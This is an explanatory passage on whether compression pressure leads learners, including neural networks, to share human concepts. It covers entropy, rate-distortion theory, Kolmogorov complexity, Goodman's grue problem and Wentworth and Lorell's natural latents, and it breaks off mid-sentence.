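# Does compression pressure make learned concepts converge with human concepts?

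## What it means for learned concepts to converge

Concept convergence is the tendency of separate learners, whether people, animals or computer programs, to divide up and summarise the world in the same way. Two children who grow up on different continents both acquire an idea of a dog. A neural network trained on photographs also learns to tell dogs from cats, but it is unclear how closely its idea of a dog resembles theirs. One reason to expect a resemblance is that no learner can keep everything it observes. Each has to summarise, and if only a few good summaries exist, many learners may settle on the same ones. Whether concepts converge matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people could more easily inspect and instruct a machine that shared their concepts.

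### Concepts as latent variables

A concept is a reusable summary that a learner applies to many cases. The concept "dog", for example, is a loose collection of facts (dogs bark, wag their tails and chase balls) that a person can apply to an animal they have never met. Nobody observes dogs in general, and people infer even a particular dog from what they see, hear and touch. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes this point about balls and concludes that nearly every concept in a working model of the world is a latent variable, which is a quantity included in a model to explain observations but not itself observed directly. Whether an animal is a dog is a latent variable with two values, and it explains why barking and tail-wagging tend to occur together.

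A learner's ontology is all the concepts it has. One ontology may have separate concepts for dogs and wolves, another may have a single concept that covers both, and a third may have only "thing that barks". A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, the activations of its internal units, and this list is its representation of the input. Photographs of a spaniel and a poodle produce different lists. If the network has a concept of a dog, it lies somewhere in the pattern of such lists rather than in a word.

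Not every latent variable is a concept a person would recognise. The essay compares the typical latent variable to a zipped file, which is shorter than the original and preserves its contents but makes no sense to a reader.

### Information and code length

Suppose a learner watches a park through a camera and a microphone and records whether each passing animal barks and whether it wags its tail. Of every ten animals, four do both, four do neither, one only barks and one only wags its tail.

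The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that an ideal code spends on recording its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Half the animals bark, so the entropy of barking is 1 bit. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable for someone who already knows another:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Wagging agrees with barking eight times in ten, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tail of an animal whose voice the learner has heard. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

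$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

In the park it is 0.28 bits. It would be zero if barking and wagging were unrelated, and one bit if they always went together.

These quantities tie prediction to compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no code from which the original is fully recoverable can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its source. A technique known as arithmetic coding comes very close to that limit. The coder begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol in turn, narrows it to a share proportional to the probability that the learner gave that symbol. Barking had probability one half, so the interval halves; wagging after a bark had probability 0.8, so four fifths of that half remains. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence, and a wide interval needs only a short number. The total length is approximately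 the sum that *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives for language models, where each $x_i$ is a token, a word or piece of a word:

$$\sum_{i} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

An animal that barks and wags therefore takes 1.32 bits to encode, and the rarer animal that barks without wagging takes 3.32. A learner that uses the connection between barking and wagging needs 1.72 bits per animal on average, while one that treats them as unrelated needs 2. The difference is exactly the mutual information between the two traits, which the second learner doesn't use. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) states that, in general, the expected code length is at most the entropy of the source, plus the model's excess prediction loss, plus 2 bits of overhead.

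Developers train language models to lower this loss, which is why *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as having a maximum-compression objective. But the equivalence is incomplete, because prediction loss alone doesn't penalize a complicated model. Decoding the file also requires the model, so a strict count would add the bits that describe the model's parameters, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges.

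### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is the source of the best-known claim that economical learners end up with the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

- The world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it.
- Many kinds of learner find the same small summaries.
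- These summaries are, for the most part, the concepts that people use.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth uses a water bottle to illustrate a small summary. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise erases most of the remaining detail before it can affect anything at a distance. Wentworth combines the claims about shared summaries and the structure of the world, and treats the explanation that abstractions consist of information relevant at a distance as a separate part of his hypothesis. Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his research programme, separates this explanation from the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The separation is useful because learners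 could agree for some reason other than the one in Wentworth's mathematics.

The three parts do not have equal support. For the first, Wentworth argues in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that science could hardly work as it does if compact summaries were rare. Physicists, for example, relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in one short equation and ignore the individual molecules. This is a good argument that such summaries exist, but it doesn't show that a different kind of learner would pick the same ones.

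Wentworth argues for shared summaries from how quickly infants learn words. There are so many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, on his rough count, a learner would need about 2 to the power of a million examples to find the right one by elimination. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts when they learn the word. Natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from, but so could the fact that babies have much the same brains, bodies and surroundings as the adults who teach them.

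Convergence also depends on what the learners observe. A latent variable is useful because it helps compress a particular stream of observations, so learners with different streams may need different variables. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* imagines visitors from another planet who might arrive without any of our concepts and acquire some of them only after observing their new surroundings. The paper applies the same caution to language models, which have mostly observed text written by people rather than the physical world. A language model may share the concept "dog" because of the structure of animals or because of the habits of English speakers.

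### Four senses of convergence

People who say that two learners have converged may mean any of four things.

- Equal predictions: the learners assign the same probability to every observation.
- Translatable latent variables: the value of one learner's latent variable fixes the value of the other's, so that the conditional entropy of one given the other is zero, or close to it. Natural latents are the variables for which this is guaranteed.
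- Similar geometry: the learners' representations place the same pairs of inputs near each other and the same pairs far apart, with a husky close to a wolf, say, and both far from a teapot. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a conjecture about neural networks, concerns this kind of agreement.
- The same category boundaries: the learners apply "dog" to the same animals, including the doubtful ones.

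Equal predictions imply none of the other three, and the park is enough to show it. Imagine three learners there. The bark learner has one latent variable, "barker". It supposes that half of all animals are barkers and that tails agree with voices 80% of the time. The wag learner does the reverse: it starts from "wagger" and predicts the voice from the tail. The dog learner posits an unseen kind, "dog", to which half the animals belong. Dogs bark with probability 0.887 and, independently, wag with probability 0.887; for other animals both figures are 0.113. All three models yield the same forecast, with 40% of animals doing both, 40% neither and 10% each of the mixed cases. They also yield the same code length, 1.72 bits per animal. Inside, they differ:

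| Animal | Share | Bark learner's value for "barker" | Wag learner's value for "wagger" | Dog learner's probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barks and wags | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Only barks | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only wags | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Translation fails because knowing whether an animal is a barker leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is a wagger. The geometry also differs, since the bark learner puts the two mixed kinds of animal at opposite ends of its scale, while the dog learner puts them at the same point. The bark learner and the wag learner also classify one animal in five differently.

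More observations would narrow the choice. If the learners also observe paw prints, which are as reliable a sign of a dog as the other two, barking alone no longer explains why wagging and paw prints go together. The bark learner then has to posit something more, but a single variable that combines barking and wagging would be enough, so the learner still need not posit "dog".

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives a more extreme example of good performance without shared structure. A system could encrypt all its inputs and decrypt all its outputs, so that its internals look like pure noise, and still behave optimally. He concludes that optimal behaviour cannot by itself explain why learners agree. He expects the explanation to involve robustness, meaning that a strategy keeps working when the data change a little, and breadth, meaning that many neighbouring settings of a system's parameters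 work about equally well.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine with popularising the problem they call indeterminacy, which is that models can make all the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. Quine's example is a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit". A colleague writes down "undetached rabbit part", and no later observation favours either translation, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the obvious test, in which the translator points at the rabbit's ear and then its foot and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied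 that the native words for "is the same as" might equally mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, but Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine, arguing that some alternative translation, however odd, will always fit the answers.

Quine's general method for constructing such alternatives was the proxy function, which replaces every object with a stand-in and adjusts every predicate to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes a version in which a dog's stand-in is its complement, which is all of space and time except the dog. "Barks" becomes "is the complement of something that barks", and every sentence keeps its truth value.

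This failure is milder than the one in the park. Dogs and their complements match one to one, so a person who knows which dog is meant also knows which complement is meant, and the conditional entropy is zero. The two ontologies therefore translate perfectly by Wentworth and Lorell's standard, even though they refer to different things. In the park, the bark learner and the wag learner lack information about each other's variables, and relabelling can't supply it.

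Quine also concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, because he allowed only outward behaviour to settle meaning. The problem of convergence does not require a conclusion this strong. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Whoever was right about language, a researcher who studies a neural network can examine its activations as well as its behaviour. In the park example, the activations would show whether the latent variable followed the voice or the tail.

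### From compression to human values

The hope that people could state their values in a machine's own concepts depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Learning applies compression pressure, which is anything that rewards a shorter description of the data or a simpler model of it.
2. The pressure has shared solutions, so that different learners arrive at summaries that translate into one another.
3. Human concepts lie among those solutions.
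4. People can state their values in those concepts.

Language models are under compression pressure almost by definition, since training loss and code length are the same quantity. But the three learners in the park show that this pressure doesn't ensure that learners reach the same solution. For that, something beyond accurate prediction is needed, whether a penalty on complicated models, a richer set of observations, or some feature of the world that leaves little choice of solution. Even then, machines could agree closely with one another on categories that suit their data and hardware, while people kept using categories that suit human bodies and needs.

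Wentworth supports the claim about values by arguing that people care about things like trees, windows and trousers, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Anyone with a sound theory of abstraction could therefore search for human values among a few high-level concepts instead of among all possible preferences over the microscopic state of the universe. Narrowing the search this way would not show that anyone can find the right concept inside a given machine, or that the machine acts on it. The machine's concept would also have to match the human one closely at the boundaries. If someone asked the wag learner to protect every animal that barks, and "wagger" were the only concept it could use to represent the instruction, it would leave one barking animal in five unprotected.

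## What compression settles and what it leaves open

Concepts are lossy, unlike the codes described so far, from which the original data can be recovered exactly. Someone who remembers only that a dog walked past has lost the dog's size, colour and gait. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy codes, precisely defines the best summary for a given learner, but that summary may differ between learners.

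### Trading bits against errors

The theory starts with a source $X$ that produces observations with known probabilities. A code replaces each observation $x$ with a summary $\tilde{x}$, and a distortion function $d(x,\tilde{x})$ gives the cost of treating $x$ as if it were $\tilde{x}$. The rate is the number of bits that the code keeps about the source on average, which is the mutual information between observation and summary. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate at which the average cost stays within a limit $D$:

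$$R(D) = \min_{p(\tilde{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\tilde{x})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\tilde{X})$$

Martínez (2024), in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, illustrates the rate-distortion function with tosses of a fair coin. A perfect record takes 1 bit per toss. With no record, the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. With half a bit per toss, the lowest achievable error rate is 0.11. Half a bit is an average over many tosses, and *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (2022) describes the function as the rate needed when a code compresses many samples jointly. A learner that has to label each object separately usually does somewhat worse.

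The same problem has a trade-off form, in which the learner minimises a single sum:

$$I(X;\tilde{X}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(x,\tilde{x})]$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the weight, in bits, given to each unit of error. The best code assigns observation $x$ to summary $\tilde{x}$ with a probability proportional to $p(\tilde{x})\,e^{-\beta d(x,\tilde{x})}$, where $d$ measures the error, so larger errors become exponentially rare as $\beta$ grows. *Optimal compression in human concept learning* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2024) treats the summaries as concepts, each with a prototype that is the average of the observations it covers. When $\beta$ is zero, one prototype covers everything. As $\beta$ rises, more prototypes appear, until in the limit each observation has its own concept.

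### Where the cost of an error comes from

Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion function as given. Researchers who apply it to colour naming, for instance, must first decide how bad it is to mistake one shade for another. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) regard this as the theory's main problem, since an arbitrary choice of distortion function is in effect an arbitrary choice of features. Their example is recorded speech. A transcript is far shorter than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses the voice, and nothing in the recording determines whether the voice matters.

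Their proposal, the information bottleneck, replaces the distortion function with a second variable $Y$ that the learner wants to predict. The learner minimises

$$I(\tilde{X};X) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};Y)$$

so it spends as few bits as it can on the observation while keeping information about $Y$. A cost of errors then follows from the probabilities. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y\mid\tilde{x})$, a measure of how far the forecast of $Y$ from the summary departs from the forecast that the full observation would support. If $Y$ is whether an animal falls ill after eating a berry, then a red berry and a blue berry that carry the same risk cost nothing to confuse.

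This is useful because a learner can often observe $Y$ when it could not write down a distortion function. But the learner still has to choose $Y$. Tishby and colleagues point out that for a speech recording, $Y$ might be the words or the speaker's identity, and each calls for a different summary of the recording. Imel and Zaslavsky combine the two approaches in a distortion function that is a weighted average of the error in reconstructing an object's features and the error in predicting its label. The information bottleneck is the special case in which only the label counts. Learners can therefore also differ in how they weight the two errors.

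### Two learners with one bit each

The best code depends on the distribution of the source, the penalty for errors and the number of bits available. A small example shows the effect of each. Objects are edible or inedible, and large or small. Half of all objects are edible, and half of all objects are large. Learner A's penalty is 1 for a mistake about edibility and 0.2 for a mistake about size. Learner B's penalties are the reverse. Each learner can give every object a one-bit label and must later guess both attributes from the label.

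Suppose first that the attributes are independent. A does best to sort by edibility. It never errs about edibility and guesses the size wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. B sorts by size, with the same expected loss. A's "edible" and B's "large" agree on 50% of objects, which is no better than chance.

Now suppose that the attributes match 90% of the time, so most edible objects are large and most inedible ones are small. A still sorts by edibility, but it can now predict size from the label with 90% accuracy. Its loss falls to 0.02, and so does B's. Their labels agree on 90% of objects, although their objectives have not changed. With two bits per object, each learner keeps both attributes.

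| Attributes | Bits per object | Each learner's cost | Cost to A of using B's labels | Objects on which labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Match 90% of the time | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Either | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Redundancy in the world produces the agreement in the second row. It also reduces A's loss from adopting B's labels, from 0.4 when the attributes are independent to 0.08 when they usually match.

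Compression pressure doesn't always make learners converge, and a tight budget can make learners with different aims agree less. With two bits the learners here agree completely. With one bit each must discard something, and what it discards depends on its aim, so they may agree only by chance. With zero bits they agree again, but only because both treat every object alike.

Agreement on 90% of objects is also not enough to translate A's labels into B's. Knowing A's label only reduces the uncertainty about B's from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. All the disagreements are about large inedible objects and small edible ones.

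Redundancy spread over many attributes has a stronger effect. Martínez imagines things with nine features typical of birds, such as wings, feathers and eggs that hatch. A hidden variable with two values, bird or not, predicts each feature correctly 95% of the time. An exact description of one thing takes about 3.6 bits. A single bit cuts the share of wrongly guessed features from 50% to 5%, and the remaining 2.6 bits describe exceptions, such as a bird that doesn't fly. The one-bit code records whether the thing is closer to having all nine features or none, which amounts to a majority vote.

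Suppose, with the same numbers, that two learners care about different features. If one cares only about wings and the other only about eggs, each sorts by its own feature and they agree on 90.5% of things. If each cares equally about three features, none of them shared, each sorts by a majority vote among its three and they agree on 98.6%. Both then come close to tracking the hidden variable, although neither cares about it for its own sake.

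This result depends on error penalties that treat the features fairly evenly. Martínez notes that if the penalty for an error depends only on distance from some focal point, the best categories are concentric bands around that point. For example, if an animal needs to know only how far it is from its nest, two trees at the same distance on opposite sides of the nest belong in the same category, regardless of how the trees cluster.

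Learners can differ even when all three inputs are the same. If mistakes about edibility and size each carry a penalty of 1 and the attributes are independent, sorting by either attribute gives an average penalty of 0.5, so the theory doesn't determine which one a learner will use. Tishby and colleagues note more generally that a joint search for the best categories and prototypes need not have a unique solution.

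The requirement of one label per object also matters. A learner that encoded long runs of objects together could reduce A's loss in the independent case from 0.1 to about 0.076, still using one bit per object. It would get edibility wrong in 1.5% of cases but get size right in 70% instead of 50%. However, no part of such a code means "edible", so the learner would reduce the loss by giving up a label that it could apply to a single object.

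### The shortest program

One way to avoid choosing a cost function is to forbid errors and ask for the shortest exact description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, a computer or programming language that can imitate any other. The definition needs no probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician and one of the theory's three independent founders, wanted this because he thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it was unclear how to apply them to the information in a novel (quoted in Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

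A short description can also separate pattern from accident. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example, a compact description of astronomical observations consists of the laws of gravity and a list of measurement errors. More generally, the first part of a description can specify a set $S$ that contains the data, and the second part can pick out the data within that set:

$$K_U(x) \le K_U(S) + \log_2 |S| + \text{constant}$$

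A two-part code can describe 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, 700 of them heads, by giving the number of heads in about 10 bits and then the order of the tosses in about 876. This separates the pattern (the number of heads) from the noise (the order) without anyone having to say in advance which matters. If every learner divided its data this way, they would all keep the same summary.

The difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every $x$,

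$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes $U$ behave like $V$. Putting it in front of a program written for $V$ lets $U$ run that program, and the interpreter's length does not depend on $x$. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) gives an explicit construction. It numbers all the programming languages and builds a machine that reads some zeros, then a one, and then a program. The number of zeros specifies the language, so a program in language number $e$ needs at most $e + 1$ extra bits. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains for LISP and Python, the constant may be large, but it is irrelevant for long enough strings.

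Kolmogorov expected an object's complexity to differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, between reasonable description languages. On that estimate, the choice of language makes little difference to the complexity of *War and Peace* but largely determines the complexity of a short sentence.

The theorem compares the lengths of programs and leaves open what they contain. The three learners in the park all needed 1.72 bits per animal but had different latent variables. The shortest program also need not be organised into concepts.

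### Grue

Nelson Goodman devised the standard example of a hypothesis whose simplicity depends on the language. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some fixed future time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before $t$. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the first predicts that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

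The reference to a time in the definition of "grue" does not show that "grue" is more complicated than "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green object as one that is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so in their language the definition of "green" would refer to a time.

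*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) states the puzzle in terms of programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones also needs a counter. Neth describes a "gruesome" universal machine, with different basic operations, on which the second program is shorter. A learner that preferred short programs on that machine could predict a one after seeing ten zeros.

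Goodman's own answer was that "green" is preferable to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Entrenchment explains why people who inherit a language agree with one another, but it gives no reason to expect the same choice from learners with a different history, which are the learners that matter for convergence.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in the 70 years since Goodman's book, and bases its own on direct measurements and a precise notion of complexity. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, criticizes the riddle's need for a perfect symmetry between green/blue and grue/bleen. Real learners seem to lack that symmetry. A camera's sensor responds to wavelength and contains no clock, so it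 can detect green by itself but would need the date to detect grue. If that is right, learners with similar sensors have a reason to start from similar basic terms, but that reason comes from how they are built, not from compression.

### When the choice of language matters

The constant matters when it is large compared with the number of bits a learner can save in describing the data. A learner in the park saves 0.28 bits per animal by using the connection between barking and wagging. If its language needs 300 extra bits to state that connection, the learner must see about 1,100 animals to make up for them. If it needs 30,000 extra bits, that number rises to about 110,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes for similar reasons that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences. It adds that a learner can make almost any sequence long by placing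 its prior knowledge in front of the new data.

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) has a theorem that the choice of language can overwhelm any finite body of data. This is consistent with the result above, though it seems to contradict it. Enough data will outweigh the difference between any two languages fixed in advance, but if the data are fixed first, someone can always construct a language contrived enough to outweigh them. *LT^2C^2* (2013) gives the extreme case: for any given sequence, there is some machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.

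Data also help to choose between rival hypotheses only if the hypotheses disagree about them. Even a million emeralds examined before $t$ can't separate green from grue, though a single one examined afterwards would. Two learners can therefore agree on all their training data and still have concepts that diverge in new conditions.

Even unlimited data may not make real learners converge. Neth considers Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method that weights each program of length $\ell$ by $2^{-\ell}$ and lets all programs contribute to the forecast. Any two versions of the method, built on different universal machines, almost surely converge as shared data accumulate. But no computer can carry out the calculation, so a real learner has to approximate it, and approximations are not guaranteed to converge.

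The reason is an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any method of prediction that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit that the method does not consider more likely than not. The method never does better than guessing, and it assigns the complete sequence a probability of zero. Another method may give the same sequence a positive probability. For a learner that treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, the construction can produce an endless row of zeros. That learner keeps giving each new zero a probability of one half, while a learner that allows for constant sequences soon becomes almost certain that the next bit will be zero. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that when two learners rule out different possibilities in this way, there is some chance that shared evidence will drive them towards maximal disagreement.

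The remaining reply is that actual learners resemble one another more than arbitrary machines do. Attempts to define a natural universal machine have failed so far. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes an attempt to rate machines by how briefly other machines could simulate them, but the resulting equations had no solution. Requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because the reference machine must still be chosen. But two learners can converge without a uniquely correct language if each can define the other's basic terms briefly.

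*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why a short definition is enough. A speaker of the grue language can define "green" once and use the new word from then on, so the awkward vocabulary adds the length of one definition rather than extra length at every use. The essay compares this to a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function $17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$. A sensible programmer would use the function to define multiplication and then forget the function. Compression pressure gives a learner the same reason to define any term it would use often, whatever terms it started with.

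The essay makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power. If one language allows expressions nested to any depth and the other allows only two levels, a hypothesis that is short in the first can be exponentially longer in the second, and adding a single definition to the second language will not close the gap. Someone who didn't know about differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only through an enormous table of precomputed solutions, and would find it no simpler than Ptolemy's epicycles.

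## When one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's

The bark learner and the wag learner make identical predictions, but neither can compute the other's latent variable from its own. In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a theorem that identifies a type of latent variable, called a natural latent, that avoids this problem. If one learner has a natural latent, any other learner that makes the same predictions can compute it from its own latents, provided those latents fully explain how the parts of the data are related.

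The theorem grew out of Wentworth's earlier telephone theorem, which *Natural Abstractions* sets out formally. The telephone theorem concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message whispered down a line of people. Over an infinitely long chain, information about the first variable is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Wentworth's first candidates for natural abstractions were the quantities that the chain conserves.

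### Mediation and redundancy

Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the park these could be an animal's voice and its tail. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they agree on where one part ends and the other begins. Each also has a latent variable $\Lambda$ that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. This requirement is called mediation:

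$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous one.

The second condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Each part of the data must be enough by itself to fix the value of her latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

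If the parts are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, since any one patch shows it.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Suppose the gas is divided into chunks that are not too close together. Each chunk has enough particles to give a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chaotic motion destroys nearly everything else that distant chunks might have in common, so temperature also mediates between them. Both conditions hold only approximately.

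A far more capable learner would probably need temperature too. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (Soares, 2023) considers predicting the velocity of one gas particle after a long time. A learner that knew the starting positions and velocities precisely enough, and had enough computing power, could simulate the whole gas. With much less information or computing power, even a superintelligent learner can only use the average energy per particle and the standard distribution of velocities that follows from it, because no subtler quantity would improve the forecast.

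Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition in a draft from March 2025. A learner only had to be able to ignore any one part of the data, such as a single pixel of the photograph, without losing information about the latent. The draft also allowed latents with their own randomness, so the theorem needed an extra assumption that Alice's and Bob's latents are related only through the observations. The September condition is simpler but excludes some latents. When Wentworth and Lorell announced it, they thought they had proved that the existence of a latent meeting the weaker condition always implies the existence of one meeting the September condition. The proof had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

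Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood also found a mistake in a related result about resampling, a way of constructing latents from the data. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a replacement that uses a different measure of error. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, reports further attempts to derive the stricter kind of latent from the looser kind. None of this undermines the September theorem, but it leaves open how many latents the theorem covers.

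### Why translation is guaranteed

The central step is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant. Then she can calculate it from either part of the data, so $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose also that Bob's latent mediates. For any fixed value of $\Lambda_B$, the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and therefore $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's:

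$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) = 0$$

This proves that if Alice has a natural latent, Bob can translate it. His own latent may contain much more, and Alice doesn't need to know what it is. If both have natural latents, each determines the other, and the two differ only in how they label the values.

Conversely, the guarantee holds only for natural latents. Each part of the data is itself a mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. So Bob could use a copy of either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

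The park has a learner of each kind. The bark learner's latent copies the voice, and the wag learner's copies the tail. The dog learner's "dog" mediates between voice and tail, but someone who knows only whether an animal barks still has about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a dog. "Dog" is therefore not a natural latent of these two observations, and neither is "barker" or "wagger".

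### A biased coin

The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, and let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the most uncertainty that either part leaves about $\Lambda_A$. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes each batch's median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

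A rough estimate confirms the size of this error. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

The theorem shows that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, and direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

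The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. It accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Carol could account for more by recording the bias to the nearest tenth, but her two batches would then give different tenths more often. Approximate natural latents usually trade off the two errors in this way.

### The smallest mediator

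The theorem connects natural latents to compression. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it, so his entropy is hers plus whatever his latent contains in addition:

$$H(\Lambda_B) = H(\Lambda_A) + H(\Lambda_B \mid \Lambda_A)$$

A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator. If Bob reduces the entropy of his latent as far as he can while keeping it a mediator, the last term falls to zero, and his latent is the same as Alice's except for the labels.

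Pressure to shorten the description of the data doesn't have this effect. Suppose Bob encodes his latent first and then each part of the data with the help of the latent. The expected length is

$$H(\Lambda_B) + H(X_1 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) = H(X_1, X_2)$$

for every mediator that he can calculate from the data, including a plain copy of $X_1$. A larger latent costs more to encode but saves exactly as much later. What favours the natural latent is a limit on the latent itself, such as a limit on how much Bob can remember between seeing $X_1$ and predicting $X_2$.

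Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with this sort of limited bandwidth to tend towards natural latents, though this is an intuition they have not proved. They also expect natural latents in systems that must keep working when individual inputs are unreliable, because a natural latent contains everything that is redundant across the parts. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* combines the two ideas in one objective, which is to maximise the sum of the information the latent gives about each part while keeping the latent's entropy low. This resembles the information bottleneck, except that every part of the data serves as a relevant variable.

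### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the data satisfy some constraint $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with certainty and are independent given the value that the two functions share. Very few real observations meet this requirement.

Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of values occur, including (0, 1) and (1, 0). The constraint would have to hold for all of them, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ would always have to return the same constant. A constant carries no information, so it can't explain why the bits usually agree.

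*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the two conditions to older measures of what a pair of variables have in common. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that someone can recover with certainty from each variable alone, which corresponds to redundancy. Wyner common information is the least information about the pair that a mediator can carry. Mutual information is at least the first and at most the second, and an exact natural latent exists only when those two measures are equal.

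For fair bits that disagree with probability $a$, Wyner's measure is

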